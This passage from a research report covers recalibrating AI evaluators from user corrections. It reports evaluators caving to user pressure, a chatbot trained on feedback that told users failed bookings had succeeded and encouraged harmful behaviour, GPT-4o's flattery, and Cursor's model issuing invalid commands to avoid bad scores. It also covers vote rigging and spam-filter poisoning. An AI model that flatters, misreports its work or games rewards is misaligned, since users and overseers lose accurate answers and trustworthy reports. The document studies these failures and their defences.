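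On the hard puzzles, models gave in 3.5 percent of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5 percent of the time when they couldn't. Two of the models stopped giving in on puzzles when they were allowed to reason at length. An evaluator should therefore be less likely to give in when its score rests on facts it can check, such as whether a reply includes a delivery date, than when it rests on a general impression.

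The choice between a 3 and a 4 is often borderline, which makes it especially vulnerable to a user's objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models short moral dilemmas and compared their second answers with and without an objection from the user. For the ten models in the main analysis, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on borderline cases than on cases where the model had always given the same answer.

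Huang and Zhang also found that models rank differently in firmness depending on how the user objects. An opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, but a mild challenge that stated no view moved it by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 points after the opposing opinion and 21.7 after the mild challenge. An operator who tests an evaluator with only one kind of objection could easily choose the wrong model.

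Models give in more often when the argument goes on longer. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro in conversations of up to 25 turns with an AI playing a stubborn, mistaken user. On questions with a false premise, the four models asserted the falsehood in 25 to 51 percent of conversations within five turns and in 65 to 97 percent within 25. A few of these failures occurred because the model didn't know the right answer to begin with. On questions that assumed a stereotype, the range after 25 turns was 20 to 62 percent.

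Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models when they gave in. In 50 to 89 percent of those cases, depending on the model and type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position. An evaluator might likewise raise a score even though its reasoning doesn't support the increase, and an operator who keeps the reasoning could look for such mismatches.

### Whether newer models yield less

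More capable models generally give in less often when a user keeps pressing them. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in scenes where a user pressed the same demand over four messages, such as insisting that 5 × 9 is 54 or asking for a false doctor's note. The correlation between capability and giving in was −0.64 in one set of scenes and −0.69 in another. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so Parikh couldn't tell whether capability or newness mattered.

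Some of the newest models were exceptions. In one scene, a student who was leaving nursing school to run an online shop asked the model to be happy for them. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave in both times, usually after two clear warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same, although Anthropic's earlier models, from the 4.5 generation onwards, had held firm in every scene. Parikh notes that many people would find this response reasonable.

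Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, also found frequent sycophancy in recent models. They simulated longer, more natural conversations with eight models, using scenarios chosen partly because one of the eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed them. Failure rates ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 percent. Instructions to put accuracy first cut the rate to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4 percent for Gemini, but made replies colder and more likely to ignore the feelings the user had described. These drawbacks matter less in an evaluator than in a general assistant.

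### When the score should change

An evaluator that never changed its scores would be no better. If the team leader points to a sentence in reply B that answers the customer's second question, and the evaluator had overlooked it, the score should go up. It should not go up because the leader says, "I've managed this team for ten years." Pulipaka and colleagues scored giving in to pressure and refusing to accept new evidence as separate failures. Their models often gave in to pressure but never refused new evidence, even under the accuracy instructions, so making an evaluator resist pressure need not make it ignore evidence.

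Complaints are often justified. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports that a significant share of students' appeals against AI grades led to revisions. Human reviewers sometimes change their scores too. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that at ICLR, a large AI conference, 75 to 81 percent of scores stayed the same after authors replied to their reviews, and 17 to 23 percent rose. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that increases were more likely when authors backed up their clarifications with evidence. But *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers yielded to confident replies that contained no evidence.

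### How a concession looks in the record

Once the evaluator gives in, the software may store the team leader's 4 next to the evaluator's final 4. The second score only repeats the first, but the record looks like two judgements that agree. If the operator measures error from final scores, the error for reply B is now zero, so an evaluator that gives in more easily will appear more accurate. The false 4 can also become a worked example or a rule that raises later scores. Users could exploit this deliberately, but honest users who are mistaken would leave the same record.

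Kim and Khashabi's figures suggest that an evaluator's concession is weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose users dispute 100 scores with the equivalent of "The answer should be C", and half of the complaints are justified. At the average rates in the table, the evaluator would accept about 46 justified complaints and 38 unjustified ones. Its agreement would therefore raise the chance that a complaint is justified only from 50 to 55 percent. The operator should keep the score from before the argument and not count the concession as confirmation.

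### Comparing the two positions afresh

Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the dispute as an evaluation task in a new session. For reply B, the software would show the evaluator the customer's message, the reply, the rubric, and the arguments for a 3 and for a 4. It would leave out the conversation and any sign of who held which position. It should also rewrite both arguments in the same neutral style, because casual assertions can be very persuasive.

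The prompt also shouldn't reveal which score the evaluator gave first. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed evaluators random scores as if they were genuine earlier ones, and concluded that such scores compromise an evaluation's independence. The order of the two positions can affect the result too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running each comparison twice, once in each order, and declaring a tie or asking a person if the preference changes.

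If the evaluator gave in during the conversation and also prefers the 4 in the fresh comparison, the argument probably persuaded it. If it gave in but now prefers the 3, it was probably deferring to the user. If it didn't give in but now prefers the 4, it was too stubborn. New facts need a separate check, because a fresh session can't show whether the team leader's account of what happened is true.

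In Kim and Khashabi's tests, the evaluator kept more of its correct answers in a fresh comparison than in a conversation with a fully reasoned rebuttal, but it corrected fewer of its wrong ones. Their average rates imply that an evaluator that is right in four out of five disputes would end with the right answer 66 percent of the time with the comparison and 57 percent with the conversation. If it is right in only one out of five, the conversation would do better, with 64 percent compared with 58 percent.

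In the first case, rejecting every complaint would have been right 80 percent of the time, better than either method. Newer models should compare arguments more accurately, but an operator would have to test this before letting the comparison settle disputes. Until then, it is safer to use the comparison to decide which disputes a person should see first. Another way to find these disputes is to look for cases where models disagree. In *Jagged Judges*, verdicts were more likely to change under pressure when the nine models had disagreed before anyone objected.

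## Strategic corrections: exaggeration, volume and coordination

Honest users can push a standard upwards just by contesting mostly the scores that hurt them. Users willing to misreport can push it further, in whichever direction suits them.

At the support company, a team leader gains from a softer standard if bonuses depend on the share of replies that score 4 or more. A contractor paid for each passing reply also gains from a softer standard, while the manager who pays the contractor gains from a harsher one. If bonuses go to the top-ranked teams instead, raising every score equally helps no team. Team leaders would then want low scores for rival teams, or a standard that favours their own kind of work, such as a rule that replies about broken parcels don't need a delivery date.

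How far one user can get depends on how the software combines corrections.

### The average and the median

Suppose ten team leaders each report the score that an ordinary reply should get, and the software combines their answers into the evaluator's baseline. Nine think 3.0 is fair and say so, but the tenth wants 3.2.

If the software averages the reports, an honest 3.2 from the tenth leader produces a baseline of (9 × 3.0 + 3.2) / 10 = 3.02. To get 3.2, the leader needs a report x that satisfies

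(27 + x) / 10 = 3.2

which gives x = 5. By reporting the top of the scale, the leader gets exactly the baseline they wanted.

The scale limits this power. On a scale from 1 to 5, one user among ten can move the average only within a range 0.4 points wide, and one among a hundred within a range of 0.04. In the group of ten, if one user reports 5 and the other nine respond by lowering their reports to about 2.78, the average returns to 3.0. The baseline is then fair, but all ten reports are false, and the gap between them is more than two points when the real disagreement is 0.2.

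After the software sorts the reports, the median is the middle one. With nine reports of 3.0, the median is 3.0 whether the tenth leader reports 3.2 or 5, so that leader gains nothing by exaggerating.

An operator may be using one of these rules without having chosen it. Software that fits a single offset by least squares applies the average of the changes users ask for, and software that minimises mean absolute error applies their median. Some designs give one user far more power than either rule does. MemAlign can turn a single comment into a rule for every reply.

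### Moulin's theorem

The median also works when opinions are spread out. Suppose five team leaders want baselines of 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.6, so the median is 3.0. The leader who wants 3.2 is already above the median, so reporting a higher number changes nothing, and reporting one below 3.0 moves the median further from 3.2. Similar reasoning applies to the other leaders, except the one who wants 3.0 and already has it. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting.

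Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which rules are strategyproof when people have single-peaked preferences and report only their ideal points. Preferences are single-peaked if a person has one ideal point on a line and likes other points less the further they lie from it on either side. Among rules that treat everyone alike and never choose an outcome when another would suit some people better and nobody worse, the strategyproof ones all take the median of people's reports and a set of fixed extra ballots, one fewer than the number of people.

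The extra ballots let an operator decide how hard the baseline is to move. With five leaders, there are four extra ballots. If the operator sets all four at 3.0, the baseline moves only when all five leaders want it to move in the same direction. If two are at 3.0, one at 1 and one at 5, four of the five leaders have to agree on the direction. If two are at 1 and two at 5, the extra ballots cancel out and the result is the ordinary median of the leaders' ballots.

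Coordination among real people adds little under this rule. If the leaders who want 3.2 and 3.6 agree to report 5, the median stays at 3.0, because both were already above it. To raise it, they would need someone at or below the median to misreport, which would be against that person's interest unless somebody paid them.

The conditions can fail in ordinary offices, though. A team leader's first choice might be a standard soft enough for the whole team to earn its bonus, and their second choice might be one so harsh that managers scrap the bonus scheme. A moderate standard is the worst result for this leader, who may benefit from falsely reporting a 1. An even number of users causes a smaller problem. The software has to choose one of the two middle reports, because averaging them gives people near the middle a reason to exaggerate again.

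The median is also somewhat less precise than the average when everyone is honest and reports scatter around the right value in a bell curve. In a large group, the median needs about 57 percent more reports to be as precise.

### Strategic labellers in model training

A real rubric has several criteria, and users can misreport how much they care about each one. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) for models trained on several people's preferences. Each labeller compares pairs of outputs, and the goal is to train a model whose behaviour benefits the labellers most on average. Much the same problem arises when an evaluator learns from several users how to weigh its criteria.

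One of their examples has two labellers who each care about a single quality, here called accuracy for one and warmth for the other. A balanced answer contains half a unit of each quality, and a blunt answer contains three quarters of a unit of accuracy and no warmth. The method chooses the balanced answer because its total benefit is 1, compared with 0.75 for the blunt one. Now suppose the labeller who cares about accuracy pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like accuracy. The balanced answer then appears to be worth nothing to that labeller, so its apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses the blunt answer. The dishonest labeller gains a quarter of a unit and the honest one loses half a unit.

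Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone. They constructed this worst case for a proof, so it doesn't predict what a typical dishonest labeller would achieve.

A method also can't rule out lying without losing quality. With k labellers, any fully strategyproof method may deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth for ten labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. When people's preferences can take any form, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Moulin's median avoids this restriction because it assumes that preferences are single-peaked.

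Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy that restricts the problem in a similar way. They assume that each labeller's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can vary each feature independently. The second assumption could easily fail for support replies if warmer replies also tend to be longer. The method estimates each labeller's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of uncertainty, and takes the median weight for each feature separately. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins.

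The result is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates leave a little room for manipulation. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds are

gain from lying ≤ κ√(d/n)

loss of average benefit ≤ √(d/k) + kκ*√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each labeller. κ is larger when a labeller's comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model might behave, and κ* measures the same thing for the best behaviour alone.

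Halving the bound on what a liar can gain takes four times as many comparisons. The first part of the loss comes from using a median where the goal is an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second part grows with the number of people, so if an operator doubles the number of labellers, each one has to supply four times as many comparisons to keep it from growing. The factor k remains in the bound even when all the labellers want the same thing and so have no reason to lie. Few team leaders will fill in four times as many comparisons, though the real loss may be smaller because these are upper limits.

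### Many accounts, and one expert

Moulin's theorem and the newer method both count people, whereas software usually counts reports or accounts. The table uses the same nine leaders, who each report 3.0 once, and shows the baseline when the tenth leader uses different numbers of reports or accounts.

| Rule | One report of 5 | Ten reports of 5 from one account | One report of 5 from each of ten accounts |
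|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all reports | 3.20 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Median of all reports | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Average, one report per account | 3.20 | 3.20 | 4.05 |
| Median, one report per account | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

Counting one report per account stops a user from gaining influence by filing the same complaint ten times, but not by opening ten accounts. The median handles multiple accounts worse than the average does, because anyone who controls more than half the accounts can set it wherever they like without exaggerating. A smaller share is often enough to move it. If the nine honest opinions were evenly spaced from 2.6 to 3.4, four accounts reporting 5 would raise the median from 3.0 to 3.2.

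Inside a company, where each employee has one login, extra accounts are hard to get, but a team leader can still ask fifteen colleagues to submit corrections. Even if all fifteen are honest, the campaign changes whose opinions the software collects.

A lone user who is right also has no effect on the median. Suppose the broken parcel contained a lithium battery, and the reply asked the customer to post it back. Nine reviewers give the reply a 5. The tenth used to work in shipping, knows that a damaged battery can catch fire in transit, and gives it a 1. The median is 5 and the average is 4.6, so the reply passes either way.

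Kleine Buening and colleagues judge a method by how well it satisfies the labellers on average, so their theorems don't address cases where the majority has its facts wrong. Suppose an expert submits a 1 and explains it with a claim about batteries, while a rival submits a 1 just to lower the score. No formula that treats all the scores alike could tell the two apart, but someone can check the expert's claim.

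### Attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter

Bursztein, writing from inside Google in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping to train Gmail's filter to let it through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gives no figure for how far any of them moved the filter.

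People also use feedback to make a system harsher on someone else. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. Bursztein advises designers to assume that people will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users, and never to let feedback trigger a penalty without other evidence.

Bursztein recommends protecting the filter by not letting a small group of users or internet addresses supply a large share of its training data. An operator can cap the number of examples per user or give each further example less weight. If a user's second example counts for half, the third for a third and so on, ten examples count as about 2.9. The tenth team leader's ten 5s from one account would then raise the average to 3.49 instead of 4.05.

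But limits per account make accounts valuable. Bursztein says the widespread use of such limits is a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and IP addresses. An attacker can therefore get around a cap by using more accounts, though the cap still helps because those accounts cost money.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Researchers have measured how many votes manipulation would take on Arena, the site where visitors compare two AI models' answers. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that model i beats model j depends on the difference between their ratings θ:

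P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. As with an average, every vote has some effect.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated dishonest voters on a copy of the site's records. Raising the lowest-ranked model in the test by four places took 381 votes. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127, partly because models near the top had more honest votes to outweigh. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) ran a separate simulation starting from about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of rigged votes could be enough to improve a model's rank.

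Arena chooses the two models at random and hides their names until the visitor has voted. In the first study's simulation, an attacker would have needed about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 useful votes. Users of an evaluator usually choose which scores to correct, so a company doesn't have this protection.

Both studies were simulations, and Arena told the first study's researchers that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the rankings. The site is also much bigger now, with more than 82 million votes by June 2026 (Arena, 2026). Each vote should therefore matter less, although a newly added model still starts with no votes.

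The first study's researchers worked with Arena on defences. Bot detection and limits on how often one person can vote were already in place, while others, including logins, were still to come. The researchers also tested flagging suspicious voters by calculating how likely each person's votes would be if that person shared the preferences of ordinary users. This method caught crude manipulation but missed attackers whose other votes looked normal. Adding random noise to the published ratings made those attackers easier to catch but made the leaderboard less accurate.

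Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the site strengthened two of its filters in July 2025. One limits how many times a heavily repeated prompt can be counted, which removes about 10 percent of votes. The other drops conversations in which someone tries to find out which model is answering. In September 2025 Arena started removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Applying the filters more consistently in January 2026 barely changed the rankings. There may have been little manipulation left to remove, or the remaining manipulation may have resembled ordinary voting too closely for the filters to catch.

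Arena has also trained an evaluator on millions of these votes to predict which answer people will prefer, and uses it to score new models before enough human votes arrive. The evaluator's rankings correlate with later human votes at more than 0.98. If a campaign had shifted the votes, the evaluator would probably learn the shift, and the correlation could stay as high while the campaign continued. *LLM Hypnosis* shows more generally that a single ordinary user's votes can have a lasting effect on a model trained on them.

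### Steering or honest disagreement

A few votes can decide a ranking even when nobody is cheating. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes whose removal would change the order most. Removing 0.003 percent of the votes in one Arena dataset changed which model ranked first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that this was two votes out of 57,477.

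The search targeted the most damaging votes, so removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Close ratings at the top also help explain why two votes were enough. MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written questions, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.74 percent.

In both of the decisive Arena votes, a leading model lost to one ranked far below it, and a strong AI judge rated both choices as atypical. A filter for odd votes might well have removed them, which would have changed the winner. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the two visitors were careless or mischievous, or wanted something from the answer that most people don't.

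Corrections to an evaluator can be strategic or sincere, and the two can look the same in the log. If one team leader enters a 5 but actually wants a 3.2, and another enters a 5 because they believe ordinary replies deserve it, the entries are identical. Similarly, a run of similar complaints from one department may be a coordinated campaign, or the department may handle a kind of case that the evaluator scores badly.

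Tests for abnormal voting assume that honest people mostly agree. The test in the leaderboard study flags a voter whose choices are less likely than 99 percent of simulated honest ones, so it wrongly flags about one ordinary voter in a hundred. The bigger problem is that such tests can also flag people with unusual but sincere views. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, of whom 10 are trying to steer the evaluator and 50 honestly hold a different standard. If the two groups' corrections look alike, a test that catches 9 of the 10 steerers will also flag about 45 of the 50 dissenters and about 9 of the other 940 users. Only one flagged user in seven would be a steerer, and removing everyone flagged would exclude nearly all the honest dissenters.

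Who benefited from a set of corrections is weak evidence of who was behind them. Bursztein warns that attackers have boosted legitimate content with fake likes to cover their tracks or to get innocent people punished. Similarly, a team whose scores suddenly rise may have had nothing to do with the corrections that raised them.

The operator can learn more by changing what the user stands to gain. For example, the tenth team leader could score a random set of replies from every team, with the names removed. If the leader still scores them all generously, a softer standard is the more likely explanation. If the leader is generous only to replies that carry their own team's name, self-interest is more likely, though the leader may know something about those cases that the transcript leaves out.

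When someone disputes a single score, their motive hardly matters if someone independent can check the claim. Texas districts picked out tests where a higher score would help them, but a human scorer still decided each one. A request to change the shared standard is harder to check, because people can disagree about the standard without either side having a fact wrong. Self-interest doesn't prove the request is wrong either, since the team leader who would earn a bigger bonus if replies no longer needed a delivery date may also be right that customers don't miss it.

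## What happens when the recalibrated scores train other models

Suppose the support company introduces a chatbot and trains it on the evaluator's scores. The chatbot generates several replies to each complaint, the evaluator scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A wrong score, which until now might have cost somebody a bonus, can then change how the chatbot writes to every customer.

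### How training enlarges a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula for the ideal result of this kind of training. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose recalibration has added δ points to one kind of reply that would otherwise score the same as the rest. The formula then implies

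new odds = old odds × e^(βδ)

For example, suppose 10 percent of the chatbot's replies about broken parcels leave out the delivery date, and corrections like the team leader's have raised those replies' scores by 0.2 points. With the same 0.2-point scoring error, training would increase their share to 23 percent at β = 5, 45 percent at β = 10 and 86 percent at β = 20.

If the evaluator became 0.2 points more generous to every reply, the rescaling would cancel the change and the chatbot would write as before. An evaluator that is too lenient overall can therefore be harmless in training, but even a much smaller preference for one kind of reply is not. If the reward is pass or fail, however, a uniform rise lifts mediocre replies over the pass mark, and they then earn as much as excellent ones.

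A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task better. If the model occasionally produces the kind of reply the flaw favours, training can reinforce it, without the model needing to understand the evaluator or intend to fool it.

Such flaws are common in the models that developers use as rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the mistake. The study then had a chatbot write increasing numbers of candidate replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it scored higher on average and less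 common on the others, as the theory predicts.

### Training on users' approval

The best-documented cases of this kind come from chatbots trained on users' reactions to their replies. An early warning came from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), in which language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot, a small Llama model, on the best- and worst-rated ones.

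In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for advice about problems such as drug use. Only 2 percent of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, but it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

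Williams and colleagues also tried using an evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before they could be used for training. This helped in some settings. With the ticket bookings, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A current evaluator would probably catch more of this. The simulated users were also much easier to exploit than most real people, as the researchers acknowledge, so although the study shows that such training can produce these behaviors, it doesn't establish how often it will.

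A milder version of the problem reached the public five months later, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

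Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive user results. Those results were poor evidence that the model had improved, because they came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the model had just been trained to raise.

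The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

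The incident doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings, because the update also changed the model's memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

An experiment at Meta isolated the effect of user reactions much better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the company's public chatbot, which lets users mark a message with a heart. They trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, using at least a million real prompts for each.

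| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the strongest weighting, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

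Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages, so the 28 percent increase meant only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The number of replies that said "bye" rose by about 2,100 per 100,000.

The reward model had looked reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts users gave. But nobody had trained those versions to raise its predictions. An evaluator can be accurate on ordinary replies and still go wrong on replies a model has learned to produce because they score well. Han and colleagues controlled the problem mainly by lowering the weight on hearts, and they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only in replies that also score well for helpfulness.

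Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, runs this kind of loop every five hours, retraining its coding model on users' interactions and releasing a new version, according to daily.dev. Cursor found that its training program was discarding attempts in which the model issued an invalid command. Discarded attempts could not earn a bad score, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures. A support company that left unscorable conversations out of its training data could create the same incentive.

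### Twelve changed verdicts

In these cases, people or simulated users reacted to a model's replies. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested what happens when somebody changes an evaluator's verdicts instead. They trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the evaluator accepted it and 0 if it didn't, while "I don't know" always scored half a point. Answering therefore had a higher expected score only when the evaluator was more likely than not to accept the answer.

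The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama 3.1 8B originally got 12 of these right. Yue and Vance built two graders that copied an AI evaluator's rejections on the other questions, but one accepted all 12 correct answers and the other rejected them. They trained three copies of Llama with each grader, then asked the copies about former states that hadn't appeared in training. The table shows results for capitals that Llama knew before training, except in its last two columns, which cover ordinary test questions.

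| Verdict on the twelve answers | Former-state capitals refused | Present-day capitals refused | All test questions refused | Reward by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5% | 0% | 8% | 74.1 |
| Rejected | 90% | 2% | 6% | 71.4 |

Changing 1.6 percent of the verdicts made Llama refuse nearly all questions in one category. The overall refusal rate fell slightly, so a developer watching only that figure would have missed this. With a stricter grader, the refusal rate on questions about the capitals of former states rose from 31 percent when the grader accepted all twelve answers to 85 percent when it rejected four and 97 percent when it rejected all twelve.

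The model could still name the capitals. In a related test, Yue and Vance prevented a trained model from saying "I don't know", and it correctly answered 94 percent of the questions it had refused. It had learned that answering this kind of question wasn't rewarded.

Training also exaggerated differences in how harshly evaluators judged different kinds of work. One evaluator rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day ones. The models trained on its verdicts refused 89 percent of the time on former states and 5 percent of the time on present-day ones. An evaluator that is somewhat harsher on one kind of work can therefore produce a model that avoids that work almost entirely.

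Errors without a pattern had much less effect on new questions. Yue and Vance built another grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers. On the training questions, the grader rewarded 83 to 85 percent of the trained models' wrong answers. On new questions, it rewarded 35 to 36 percent, which is what chance would produce. The models had memorised individual answers but had learned no rule that applied to new questions.

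For the support company, this means an occasional mistaken correction matters less than a dozen mistaken corrections about the same kind of reply. Selection skew and steering both tend to produce such clusters, because users contest the scores that affect them. But the experiment used small models and short factual answers, and involved no users. In a different task, on refusing requests, the evaluators' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so it is unclear how far the result extends to longer replies.

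### From votes to corrections

None of these cases shows how a user's correction to an evaluator affects another model trained on its scores. OpenAI and Meta used votes on a chatbot's replies as a reward, and Williams and colleagues simulated such votes. Meta's users influenced an evaluator, because their reactions trained the model that predicted hearts, but they never saw its scores or tried to correct them. Yue and Vance changed an evaluator's verdicts by hand.

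The effect of training should carry over, because the training program uses only the scores, regardless of their source. It is less certain whether user corrections would produce equally harmful scores. A team leader with a rubric is judging whether a reply served its purpose, while someone who taps a heart may just be saying goodbye. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also conjectures that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt judges the reply, because that person may share the prompt's mistake. That applies more to a chatbot's users than to a team leader reviewing a customer's complaint.

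In another way, corrections are riskier than votes. One heart among a million training examples has almost no effect. But if the company's software turns a team leader's comment into a rule, as MemAlign does, that comment can change the verdict on every reply of a certain kind. Yue and Vance's stricter grader rejected only four of the twelve answers, and that was enough to make Llama refuse most questions about the capitals of former states. A badly worded rule could easily change that many verdicts at once.

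### When the model and the evaluator move together

Once the company has trained its chatbot, team leaders review the replies it produces. Their corrections recalibrate the evaluator, whose scores train the next version of the chatbot. The chatbot therefore influences what its own evaluator learns from.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how this can spread an unwanted habit. They deliberately trained a model so that, on some prompts, its better replies tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the replies by helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learned from the best and worst reply to each prompt. Only the best reply contained the word in 41 percent of these pairs, and only the worst did in 0.1 percent. People's judgments of replies in a separate survey showed a similar pattern.

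When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the word "AI" higher 79 percent of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77 percent of the time, because the rankings showed which replies were better but not why. Further training on the reward model's preferences raised the share of replies containing the word from 19 to 100 percent. GPT-4.1 also rated the replies as better after this training, so quality checks would have shown only an improvement.

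Collecting new judgements helped, but slowly. Hahm and colleagues retrained the reward model on fresh replies in each round, then started again from the original model. The habit spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and its spread slowed substantially only in the fifth. By then, most of the new comparisons were between two replies that both contained "AI", so they no longer taught the reward model to prefer replies containing it. But the quality of the replies also improved more slowly. If a company kept training the same chatbot instead of starting again, its reviewers might never see a reply without the habit to compare with the others.

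The team leaders' explanations could help, since a leader can write that a reply was good despite an irrelevant phrase, but only if the leader notices the phrase. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and habit, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

Agreement between the evaluator and the team leaders can rise during such a loop even if neither becomes more accurate. Suppose they agree on 95 percent of replies without a delivery date, because both have come to accept them, and on 80 percent of the others. If half of all replies lack a date, overall agreement is 87.5 percent. If training then raises that share to 95 percent, agreement rises to about 94 percent. Neither standard has changed, but the chatbot produces fewer of the replies on which they disagree more often. The team leaders may then get used to seeing no dates, which would strengthen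 the feedback loop described earlier.

Users can also stop the loop. If the chatbot answered a new complaint with a cheerful goodbye, team leaders would mark the reply down, and their corrections would teach the evaluator to score such replies lower. The danger is greater when team leaders share the evaluator's taste or can't see the fault, as with the failed ticket bookings.

A habit can also outlast the reward that created it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that didn't involve user corrections. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT favoured replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. Replies with that personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. During training, the words also became more common in replies without the personality,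 by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then found many examples of the words in the model-written text it was using to train GPT-5.5.

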